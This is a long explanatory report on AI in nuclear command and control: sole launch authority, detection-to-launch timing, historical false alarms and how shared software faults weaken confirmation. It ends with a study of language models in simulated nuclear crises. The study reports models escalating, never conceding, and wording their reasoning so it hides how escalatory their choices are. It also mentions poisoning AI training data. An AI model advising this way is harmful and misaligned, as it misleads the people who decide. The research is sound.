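# Who is responsible when AI speeds up nuclear decisions, and how unclear responsibility destabilises nuclear governance

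## How a nuclear decision is made and who answers for it

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each has rules about who may order their use and how the order reaches the people who fire them. The rules must ensure that the weapons always work when the legitimate leader gives the order, even during a surprise attack, and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named the conflict between these two demands the always/never dilemma. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, compared all nine states and found that each balances the two demands slightly differently.

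Militaries are now using artificial intelligence to help warn leaders and prepare their options, and several nuclear-armed governments have responded with assurances that a human will always make the final decision. The value of this assurance depends on what the human's role was before AI. Even without AI, the person deciding has little time and little information, and other people have prepared nearly all of the decision in advance.

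In American doctrine, *nuclear command and control* is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. *Nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, software and procedures through which leaders receive warning, decide and give orders. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the American general John Shanahan (2025) calls the first the ways and the second the means, and complains that people often confuse them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The distinction matters because the two can change independently. Engineers can replace the systems through which the president learns what is happening while the president's authority stays the same.

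### Sole authority

In the United States, the president alone may order the use of nuclear weapons. The rule dates from August 1945. The military was planning to drop a third atomic bomb on 19 August when President Harry Truman told its leaders not to use another without his explicit approval (Kos and Gibbons, *A Sobering Duty*, 2025). The National Security Council put the principle in writing in 1948, and presidents have held this *sole authority* ever since. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president does not need the agreement of generals or legislators, and they cannot overrule a launch order.

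Advisers have considerable influence in practice but almost no legal role. General Mark Milley, when he was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. Even the secretary of defense's role is unclear. Lewis and Tertrais cite two conflicting accounts. A Pentagon official testified in 2017 that the order passes through the secretary, while William Perry, a former secretary, says that it can go straight to the commanders and that the secretary has no authority to stop it.

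The one legal limit is that officers must refuse an unlawful order. The laws of armed conflict require a strike to be necessary and proportionate and to distinguish military targets from civilians. Military lawyers check the prepared strike plans against those rules long before any crisis. The Congressional Research Service thinks legal doubts raised during a crisis would more likely lead to consultations and a changed order than to a refusal.

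### From detection to launch

The most detailed public timetable comes from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman missile launch officer whom the National Security Archive (2019) describes as the most persistent and well-informed critic of launching on warning. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) covers an attack by Russian land-based missiles, with minutes counted from their launch.

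| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the rocket plumes |
| by 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and dial in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the response options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and warning teams confirm the attack |
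| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives the order and proves their identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon command centre formats and transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate it, set targets, unlock the missiles and send launch signals |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate in the United States |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin launching |
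| 50–60 | American warheads strike Russia |

The satellite data go simultaneously to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Omaha, which is responsible for the nuclear mission; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Ground radars then provide an independent check. They work on a different physical principle, so a fault that produces a false reading from an infrared sensor is unlikely to produce one from a radar too. But with a range of about 3,000 miles, they cannot detect a missile until roughly ten minutes into its flight. By then, on Blair's timetable, the president has already heard the options. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the fullest recent account of the process, points out that a president under this much pressure might order a launch before the radars provide any data.

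The president joins a conference call that has already been growing for several minutes. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers first try to work out what the warning means, then bring in more senior people, and add the president only if they need to. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, describes formal stages, from conferences that assess a threat, through conferences on a missile attack, to a final one that executes orders. In 1979 an error with a training tape at NORAD reached only the first stage. In a massive surprise attack, though, these stages are compressed and the president joins almost at once. About ten other senior people should be on the line. Blair notes that some fail to connect in time, both in exercises and in real events, and that those who do connect only listen unless the president asks for their views.

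The options come from the "black book", a set of prepared strike plans that a military aide carries near the president in the briefcase known as the football. Jimmy Carter complained that the original plans were too dense for a quick decision, so planners boiled them down, and a former aide to Bill Clinton compared the result to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can also do nothing and wait for the attack to land, or ask for a new plan. In the time available planners could build only a small strike, and lawyers would still have to review it. (Public knowledge of all this is patchy. Knight-Boyle puts communications equipment in the briefcase, while the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* says it holds plans and no such gear.)

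To give the order, the president uses a code on a card called the "biscuit". The code proves that the caller is the president, but it does not fire the weapons. The Pentagon centre then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, and launch crews compare its codes with codes in their own safes. From this point on, people check only whether the order is genuine, not whether the attack is real. Even the checks on the order are imperfect. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

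Land-based missiles are grouped in squadrons of 50, each with five crews of two officers. Any two crews can launch the squadron's missiles by turning their keys, so the launch would go ahead even if the other six officers refused, as Knight-Boyle observes. Land-based missiles can launch as little as two minutes after the order, while submarines need about fifteen minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm either kind of missile after launch.

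### How long the president has

Estimates of the time available for the decision itself vary widely, mostly because people count different steps. Jeffrey Lewis, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, starts with a flight time of just under thirty minutes, subtracts two minutes for launching land-based missiles or twelve for submarines, and gets a maximum of 18 to 28 minutes for everything else, including detection and assessment. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten minutes for the president alone, and Blair's figure is about seven. An interactive timeline by the Nuclear Threat Initiative leaves "at best 2-3 minutes" once officers have established that an attack is under way and ruled out a false alarm. Later accounts take many of their times from Blair, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and no one has ever used the procedure in response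 to a real attack.

All these figures are for missiles launched from Russian territory. Missiles from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in half the time. On Blair's timetable, the president would still be deliberating when a warhead landed at minute 15.

The deadline exists because of an option called *launch under attack*, which means launching after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. Hays calls this "launch on tactical warning" and reserves "launch under attack" for a response after the first detonations. The reasoning dates from the Cold War. A large attack could destroy missiles in their fixed silos and wreck the command system that carries the president's orders, so planners wanted Moscow to believe that the United States would launch its missiles before the Soviet ones arrived.

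William Perry and Tom Collina, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, say that American policy is "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Defenders of the option to launch under attack reply, in the Congressional Research Service's summary, that the president can wait for more information, that a president and advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed responses strengthens deterrence.

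The defenders are right that waiting is physically possible. In Blair's own table, the submarines start firing several minutes after Russian warheads have begun to land. They are the core of American *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, and they don't depend on a decision by minute 17. By waiting, the president risks losing the silo-based missiles and, more seriously, the network needed to send any order. That is a smaller loss than "no retaliation", but it might not feel smaller at minute 12, with a general on the line reading out options. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope", and wondered how anyone could apply reason at such a time.

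If the president calls to order a strike when no missiles are in the air, the authority and the officers are the same, but the officers have more time. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he would have used that time to ask questions, starting by asking his own operations centre why the president was calling about nuclear weapons. Most of the human checks in the American system consist of people asking questions like this, and they can ask fewer of them when there is less time.

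### Who decides elsewhere

The other nuclear-armed states publish less. The table follows Lewis and Tertrais, whose information dates from early 2019.

| State | Who may order use | Who else takes part | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | President | Defence minister and chief of the General Staff help prepare the authorisation; the General Staff holds the codes | Whether either man could block an order |
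| China | Central Military Commission, in practice probably Xi Jinping alone | Possibly the Politburo Standing Committee | Who would take over in an emergency; control of missiles at sea |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | Two officials, one military and one civilian, authenticate the order | Who the prime minister's nuclear deputies are |
| France | President | Head of the president's military staff reportedly adds a code; a separate chain verifies the order | Emergency succession |
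| India | Prime minister, through a Political Council | National security adviser, possibly as authenticator | Details of the alternate chain of command |
| Pakistan | A committee under the prime minister, by consensus or majority vote | Ministers and service chiefs are members | How the 2025 reforms work in practice |

Nuclear command systems often give a leader the right to order a launch but leave the means of carrying it out with officers, who have no right to order one. In the late Soviet system, according to Blair, the president and defence minister had the right to use the weapons, while the General Staff and the commanders together had the ability. This separation guards against a rogue officer but does little about a leader who is sincerely mistaken.

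Each British prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the commander of each missile submarine, with instructions in case the government is destroyed. Past options included retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgement, and going under allied command. This has an odd consequence for responsibility, because the prime minister who made the decision could well be dead by the time anyone carried it out.

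Pakistan's entry is already out of date. A constitutional amendment in late 2025 made the army chief also chief of defence forces, with full command of the division that manages the nuclear stockpile, according to Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025). South Asian Voices reports that the reform also abolishes the post of chairman of the joint chiefs and creates a new commander to oversee nuclear duties. The amendment also gives officers of the army chief's current rank lifetime immunity from prosecution, which makes him less accountable to the courts as his power over nuclear weapons increases.

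### In, on and out of the loop

Automated systems are often classified by the human's role. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can intervene in time.

Every launch procedure that Lewis and Tertrais describe keeps people in the loop, including Perimetr, the Russian system of last resort. Once someone has switched Perimetr on, officers can use it to send launch orders by rocket if nuclear weapons have detonated on Russian territory and contact with the leadership is lost. In the 1980s, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version, the "Dead Hand", which would have put humans out of the loop, but they never put it into service. In an on-the-loop arrangement, a warning network might raise the alert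 level of missile forces by itself unless an officer cancelled the change.

A human can be in the loop and still have little control over the outcome. Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that American Patriot batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 with human operators in the loop. An underground missile crew is in the loop in the strictest sense, because nothing launches until enough keys turn. Yet Knight-Boyle stresses that the crew has effectively no context for the order and no basis for judging whether it is lawful. *Meaningful human control* is a more demanding standard, which requires that the human have the time, information, understanding and authority to decide otherwise. The crew lacks the information, and a president with seven minutes to decide has the authority but may lack the other three.

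### Five senses of responsibility

"The president is responsible" can mean at least five things, and nuclear history has examples of them coming apart.

- A person can cause an outcome, like the Hawaii emergency worker who pressed the wrong button in 2018 and sent the whole state a missile alert.
- A person can hold a role, like the head of Strategic Command, whose job includes briefing the president on strike options whether or not anything goes wrong.
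- A person can deserve blame, as an officer would who knew that a warning was doubtful and kept quiet on the conference call.
- A person can be legally liable, like an American officer who disobeys a lawful launch order and faces up to five years' confinement in peacetime and possibly death in wartime.
- A person can have to give an account, like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who in 1983 rightly judged a missile warning to be false and received a reprimand for breaking protocol.

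The last of these, *accountability*, means being obliged to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Petrov's case shows why it needs its own entry, since he had to answer for what he did even though most people would say he deserved thanks. It's also possible for people who do wrong never to have to answer for it.

Responsibility was already unclear in the first nuclear decision. The documents Knight-Boyle assembles show that other people had shaped most of it, although Truman insisted in his memoirs that the final decision on where and when to use the bomb was his. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, drafted the order at the army chief of staff's request, and the secretary of war approved it. The first memo Truman read about the weapon was already based on the assumption that the United States would use it, and against Japan. As president, Truman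 could have stopped the bombings and didn't, so he still bears blame.

Those other people had names, and historians can read their memos. Suppose AI-assisted systems report with high confidence, but wrongly, that Russian missiles are on their way to the United States. On Blair's timetable, the head of Strategic Command has briefed the president by minute 10, the president has until minute 17 to decide, and warheads would start landing at minute 27. Software has helped to assemble the warning and rank the responses, and nobody on the call has time to check how it did either. If the president launches, the president clearly held the role of deciding. It is much less clear who caused the launch, who deserves the blame, whom a court could try, and who would have to explain it. What happens to these five kinds of responsibility when a human decides at machine speed, using a machine's advice?

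## Where AI enters the decision and what it does to the time for checking

On Blair's timetable, the president has heard the response options by about minute 10. By then satellites have detected heat, computers have turned it into missile tracks, and officers have assessed the tracks. Most proposals for AI in nuclear systems concern these first minutes, or the months of intelligence work and planning before them. Hardly anyone proposes to automate the launch order itself.

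Specialists disagree about how much AI is already in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Five months later more than 60 specialists met in Washington, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises their discussion, treats AI as already present in components of NC3. It lists eight places where AI could be used, from weapons research to the direction of forces, but doesn't specify which already have it. Hays takes a position between these two, writing that Strategic Command is exploring AI but that the United States has made no explicit decision to put it into the critical decision points.

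When AI entered nuclear warning depends partly on how the term is defined. Hays traces automation in American warning back to the 1950s, when the SAGE air-defence network used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptors. The next generation of early-warning radars, BMEWS, filtered cluttered signals automatically, and by the 1970s satellite systems could pick out the infrared signature of a missile plume. If pattern recognition counts as AI, then AI entered nuclear warning half a century ago. There is less public evidence for the use of machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples.

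### Six points of entry

In the table, "confirmed" means public accounts describe a system in use. "Planned" means a military body or contractor has announced work on one, and "inferred" means analysts expect one because the technology would suit the job. Nearly all the evidence is American.

| Point of entry | What goes in | What comes out | Who reads it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | Infrared and radar signals | Tracks, sorted into missiles and clutter | Warning crews | Older automation confirmed; machine learning planned |
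| Fusion of warning data | Tracks from several sensors, plus intelligence | One picture of the suspected attack | Warning teams and command centres | Computer networking confirmed; AI planned |
| Intelligence analysis | Images, intercepted signals, reports | Identified objects, summaries, possible targets | Analysts, then commanders and advisers | Confirmed in conventional war; effect on nuclear assessments inferred |
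| Attack prediction | Patterns in an enemy's movements and messages | An estimate that an attack is coming | Intelligence chiefs and advisers | Inferred |
| Option planning | Targets, available forces, likely enemy reactions | Draft or ranked strike options | Planners, Strategic Command, the president | Planned in general terms |
| Communications | Messages and the condition of each link | A route for each message | Officers and launch crews, who see only the message | Research confirmed; use in NC3 inferred |

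AI at the sensor is meant to discard false tracks before anyone has to worry about them. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. The paper also describes proposals to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and to look for odd patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest a fault. These tools would help an officer decide whether something is a missile, but Agahi says they may lack the political and military context needed to decide whether it is part of an attack.

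Fusing data from different sources is a more consequential change. NORAD began linking its warning systems through computers in 1972, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that human analysts might miss. An officer who sees satellite and radar data side by side can notice when they disagree, but one who sees only the combined picture depends on the software to show the disagreement.

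AI is already used in intelligence analysis. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to detect objects in surveillance data. Agahi reports that American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets during the 2026 war against Iran, which greatly shortened the process. She cites the 28 February strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about relying on such assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence.

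Attack prediction is the most speculative use. Hays uses the term "predictive intelligence" for software that might identify a threat before human operators notice it, and he worries that it could suggest pre-emptive strikes faster than politicians could vet them. For option planning, he imagines something like a near-real-time wargame that would simulate an enemy's reactions and show planners choices they had missed. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, made a broad commitment to AI in 2025, telling the Senate that his command would use it "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop for all critical actions.

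Communications get less attention than they should. Software could reroute messages around jamming or a cyberattack faster than operators could, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA has been developing autonomous agents to defend military networks. Hays points out that a network that keeps reconfiguring itself might accidentally leave out a key decision-maker. Authority would then in effect pass to whoever was still connected, although nobody had chosen to transfer it.

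### The systems outside the nuclear chain

In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) argues that the most consequential risks may come from AI that changes what commanders believe, speeds up their decisions and increasingly acts on their behalf, more than from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons. Much of this AI would be in conventional command systems and surveillance platforms, which no one would list as part of NC3.

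The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and Shanahan noted in 2025 that a "staggering number" of other networks and sensors feed into the nuclear enterprise or could do so. Some of these links are deliberate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the Pentagon's strategy for joint command and control, which divides the work into sensing, making sense and acting. AI is central to the second stage, and integrating NC3 is one of the strategy's five lines of effort. Nuclear and conventional operations also share hardware. Hays notes that a satellite system certified for nuclear orders has carried mostly conventional traffic.

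An AI error could influence a nuclear decision even if no nuclear system contained AI. In one possible case, an image classifier labels a routine movement of missile trucks as preparation for launch, and a language model drops the caveat when it condenses the analyst's report. A conventional command system passes the summary to a regional headquarters, which raises its alert level, and the enemy raises its own in response. When a warning satellite then reports a launch, the people on the president's conference call already expect an attack. The leaders may not know that AI influenced what they believe. For this reason, Shanahan wants explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments that support nuclear options.

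This argument is based on how the systems connect, and there is no public case of an AI error in a conventional system reaching a nuclear warning. Leaders also received misleading intelligence before AI, and Shanahan concedes that some of the incremental effects may be much the same as before. The new risk is that several systems could contain similar models, so the same error could appear in several places and look like corroboration. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Shanahan is persuasive about where attention is needed. A ban on automated launch is fairly easy to write, but nobody has a complete list of the systems that shape a president's understanding of a crisis.

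### Who gets the saved minutes

The usual argument for AI in warning systems is that it would give leaders more time. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that software could process sensor data faster and detect an attack sooner. Hays adds that clearer warning data would allow a longer conference with more people.

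Software can save only a little time, because it can't slow a missile or make a ground radar detect one before it comes into range at around minute 10. It can only shorten the human and computer steps in between. Suppose it saves four minutes, so the president hears the options at minute 6 instead of minute 10. If the decision is still due at minute 17, the president has eleven minutes to deliberate instead of seven. But if everyone on the call still expects an answer seven minutes after the briefing, the decision comes at minute 13. Blair allows until minute 15 for radar confirmation, so the radars may not have confirmed anything by then, and the president would have less evidence to go on.

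Whether AI leaves more time for checking therefore depends on what sets the deadline. In a missile attack, the deadline is largely set by the missile's flight time, so time saved early on can go to deliberation if the procedure reserves it. Conventional operations usually have no fixed deadline, and the side that acts first often wins. American programmes are built around this advantage. Hays describes one that aims to shorten the path from detecting a target to firing on it, and a wider effort to decide and act faster than an enemy can. In these operations, any time one side saves leaves the other less time to respond. If a nuclear warning arrives during a fast conventional war, the people handling it will have been working at that pace for days.

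It also matters whether an organisation rewards speed or delay. At the Washington meeting, a panellist argued that delay can itself de-escalate, because diplomats and other human channels work slowly and with more restraint. The Federation of American Scientists contrasts this with the Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy of January 2026, which treats AI adoption as a race. Nuclear engineers have sometimes added delay on purpose. According to Hays, the electronic locks on American warheads add friction so that humans have a last chance to intervene. He recommends putting resilience ahead of speed, and warns that faster processing could bypass the sensors needed to confirm a first report.

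### Four false alarms

Four false alarms give some idea of how long checking takes. In each, the reasons to doubt the alarm came from outside the system that had gone wrong.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a mass missile attack. Software that simulated an attack to test the computers had got into the live display. The press blamed a wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could replicate the exact failure. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979) told President Carter that within sixty seconds, officers at the bomber headquarters and in the Pentagon had noticed a discrepancy between the display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and the satellites and radars, which were working normally and had detected none. In less than six minutes a conference of duty officers had judged the attack spurious. By then ten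 fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him.

Seven months later the fault was in a small computer that NORAD used to pass warning data to other command centres. It inserted random 2s into messages where there should have been zeroes. On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes the command had sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly landed. NORAD's own screen showed nothing, because its data came by another route. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning because the sensor readings, which appeared on the same boards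 as the computer's output, were blank. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) puts the time to recognise the error at two to three minutes, although the conference stayed open until minute 32. Engineers then installed a fix, but it did not prevent a similar error three days later.

In the best-known story from these years, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from waking the president when he learned in a third call that the warning was false. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, to 3 June 1980. The later date seems likelier, because three phone calls fit more easily into the half hour of the 1980 alert than the six minutes of the 1979 one, and the 2,200 missiles in the story look like the output of a computer that was wrongly inserting 2s. But the cause given in the story is an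 exercise tape, which belongs to the 1979 alert.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system alerted Stanislav Petrov to one American missile and then four more. Petrov reasoned that the United States would open a war with a barrage, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, and he distrusted the satellite system. Ground radar showed nothing, but this was weak evidence because real missiles would only have come into its view some minutes later. He decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was false, and later admitted that this was partly a guess, according to a quote in Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013). The satellite had mistaken sunlight on cloud tops for a launch.

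In January 1995 the sensor worked properly, but people misread what it had found. A Russian radar crew saw a rocket rise off Norway and separate into sections like an American Trident missile, which could have reached Russia from there in ten minutes (PBS Frontline, *a close call*). The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message never went up the chain of command, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *When Yeltsin Reached for the Nuclear Briefcase*. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, and he reportedly had ten minutes to decide. A history by the US military's European Command says Russian observers quickly saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

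People disagree about how dangerous this was. A former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. But in the BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026), the researcher Pavel Podvig gives it "three out of 10" and suspects that the briefcase scene may have been staged the next day. The Russian nuclear expert Vladimir Dvorkin saw no danger at all. The evidence for the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 is much firmer because Brown's memos are now public, although he had an obvious interest in reassuring the president.

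Better software might have prevented some of these errors. A program that checked sensor health could have flagged in 1980 that the screens showed missiles no sensor had detected, and one trained on enough examples might have identified sunlight on clouds. Software would have helped less in 1995, when the missing fact was in a letter from Norway. A system that merged all the data into one assessment could also have removed the blank sensor readings that made the duty officers suspicious.

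### How much an alarm should count

Officers who doubt an alarm are weighing two things: how reliable the sensor is, and how likely an attack was before the alarm. Bayes' rule combines them. The chance of an attack, given an alarm, is

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

where P(alarm) includes both true and false alarms.

In the false-warning case, AI-assisted systems report an attack that isn't happening. The real error rates are secret, so the numbers here are illustrative. A sensor detects 99% of attacks, and when there is no attack, it gives a false alarm in 0.1% of assessments.

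On a quiet day, the chance of an attack might be one in a million per assessment. In a billion such assessments, the sensor would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and raise about a million false alarms, so about 0.1% of alarms would indicate a real attack. In a severe crisis, the chance beforehand might be one in a thousand. With the same accuracy, the sensor would then produce 990 correct alarms and 999 false ones in a million assessments, so about half of alarms would indicate a real attack.

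A second sensor matters greatly because, if the two fail independently, they give a false alarm together only once in a million assessments.

| Evidence | Attack chance beforehand: one in a million | Attack chance beforehand: one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor gives an alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two independent sensors agree | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two sensors agree, but a tenth of each one's false alarms share a cause | 1% | 91% |

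AI makes the last row more pressing. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a shared cause, such as an AI model that processes data from both. This cause produces a double false alarm once in 10,000 assessments, about a hundred times as often as coincidence would. On a quiet day, agreement between the sensors then means a 1% chance of attack instead of 50%. In a crisis it means 91% instead of 99.9%, so the chance that the missiles don't exist rises from about one in a thousand to about one in eleven.

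Satellites and radars work in physically different ways, so they are less likely to share a sensor fault, but a fault in software that processes data from both can still affect them together. In a similar case in 1980, one small computer put false missiles on the screens of several command centres. Officers were right to check the sensors instead of comparing the screens, because the screens would have agreed on some points despite the error.

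In the false-warning case, the satellite alarm comes in the first minute, and the radars appear to confirm it some time after minute 10. The president hears that two systems agree. Whether their agreement justifies 99.9% or 91% confidence depends on how much software they share, and nobody on the call is likely to know that.

The same arithmetic also supports using AI. If better filtering cut a single sensor's false alarms tenfold, one alarm in a crisis would mean a 91% chance of attack instead of 50%, the same improvement as adding a second sensor with the shared fault. Filtering software is worth having, provided designers don't use the same model everywhere and then treat each copy's output as independent evidence.

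AI could also change how likely advisers think an attack is before any warning arrives. A prediction system that persuaded them an attack was a thousand times more likely than usual would move them from the first column of the table to the second. If it drew on the same data as the warning system, the advisers would be counting one piece of evidence twice. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom the National Security Archive cites, made the related point that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 might have ended worse at a time of serious tension with Moscow.

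Real assessments contain more information than a yes or no. Petrov's alarm specified five missiles, and a real attack would very rarely have looked like that, so his alarm was much weaker evidence than a detection rate of 99% would imply. We also can't get the real rates from the historical record. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that the American warning system had produced seven false alarms since the BMEWS radars began work in 1960, and that NORAD had assessed every one with "no" confidence. That is reassuring about the officers, but we can't calculate a rate without the number of assessments.

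### Missing data and deliberate deception

Nobody has measured how well any system detects a real nuclear missile attack, because there hasn't been one. More broadly, Su and colleagues point out that there have been too few nuclear crises to provide much training data for a machine-learning model. Missile launches are more common. In 1980 Brown counted 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year, a few of which lasted long enough or looked strange enough for bomber crews to go on alert. A model can learn from tests what a launch looks like, but examples of attacks have to come from simulations, and in 1979 a simulation was realistic enough that officers at first mistook it for a real attack.

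Testing runs into the same difficulty. To be 95% confident that a sensor's false-alarm rate is below one in a thousand, engineers need about 3,000 assessments in a row without a false alarm. To rule out, with the same confidence, a shared fault that appears once in 10,000 assessments, they need about 30,000, with both sensors running together under realistic conditions. Even then, the tests cover only the conditions engineers thought to include, so they would miss a fault caused by an unusual angle of sunlight if that angle wasn't in the test set.

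An enemy can make all of this worse on purpose. Hays's scenario for a nuclear crisis begins with months of cyberattacks, including attempts to poison AI training data. Su and colleagues add that the resulting errors would be hard to spot because such systems are opaque. Shanahan also expects fake audio or video of leaders, and disinformation that language models tailor to distort the indicators that warning analysts watch. An enemy who knows that two sensors depend on one model has good reason to attack that model, so the shared tenth in the false-warning case would no longer be a matter of chance.

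It's less obvious why a nuclear-armed enemy would want to fake its own attack, since it would be the target of the retaliation, but a third party might want to fake one. An enemy planning a real attack would have more use for a warning system that misses incoming missiles, or one that has raised so many false alarms that its operators no longer believe it. Brown saw this danger in 1980, even though no enemy was involved, and told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored".

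## What models advise in a nuclear crisis and how people weigh machine advice

At minute 10 of the false-warning case, the head of Strategic Command starts to brief the president on the response options. Suppose a decision-support system has ranked those options. Such a system is software that gathers, filters or ranks information and options for a human who formally decides. What happens next depends partly on which options the software tends to rank first and partly on whether anyone on the call is prepared to disagree with it. Researchers have mostly studied these two factors separately. They have tested commercial language models, the technology behind chatbots, to learn what software would advise. Their studies of how people treat such advice have relied on the general public and military cadets, because presidents aren't available as subjects.

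### Three models in a simulated crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation in writing, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through protests and conventional fighting, to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, without numbers or a ranking. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

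The table shows how far each model went, as a share of the sides it played.

| Model | Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 sides, counting a game against itself as two, so Gemini's 7% is a single case. It was the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war in the tournament. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the accident rule pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the ladder. Some of the games counted as tactical use may have contained only a threat of strategic strikes, because Payne's ladder ranks that threat above tactical use.

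In 95% of Payne's games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes putting forces on alert and involves no explosions. Newspapers reported the 95% figure, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) repeats it as the share of cases in which the models "reached for the nuclear trigger".

The less famous results are more worrying. No model in any game chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 available actions, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The most accommodating action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear moves. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models how to escalate but not how to give in, or that they treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation. The design may also have contributed,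 because the games had winners and losers and the instructions gave one of the leaders a risk-tolerant personality, neither of which would apply to an adviser to a real government.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a stated time limit. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every match against the other models, and it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use on one of the six sides it played. With a deadline, it crossed that threshold on all eight sides and won 75% of its matches. Claude's typical maximum escalation was about the same under both conditions. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios instead of testing the same scenarios with and without them, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario. Even so, testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended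 games would have made it look like a very cautious adviser.

The wording of the models' reasoning also matters, because a busy officer might read only the summary. In one game GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then chose an expanded nuclear campaign shortly before the deadline. Its text described the campaign as "controlled" and as several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets". In another game Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, and in the same turn it chose to threaten strategic nuclear strikes. A frank note about uncertainty would make a recommendation sound more trustworthy, but in these games it did not indicate how cautious the recommendation was.

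### The same question, five times over

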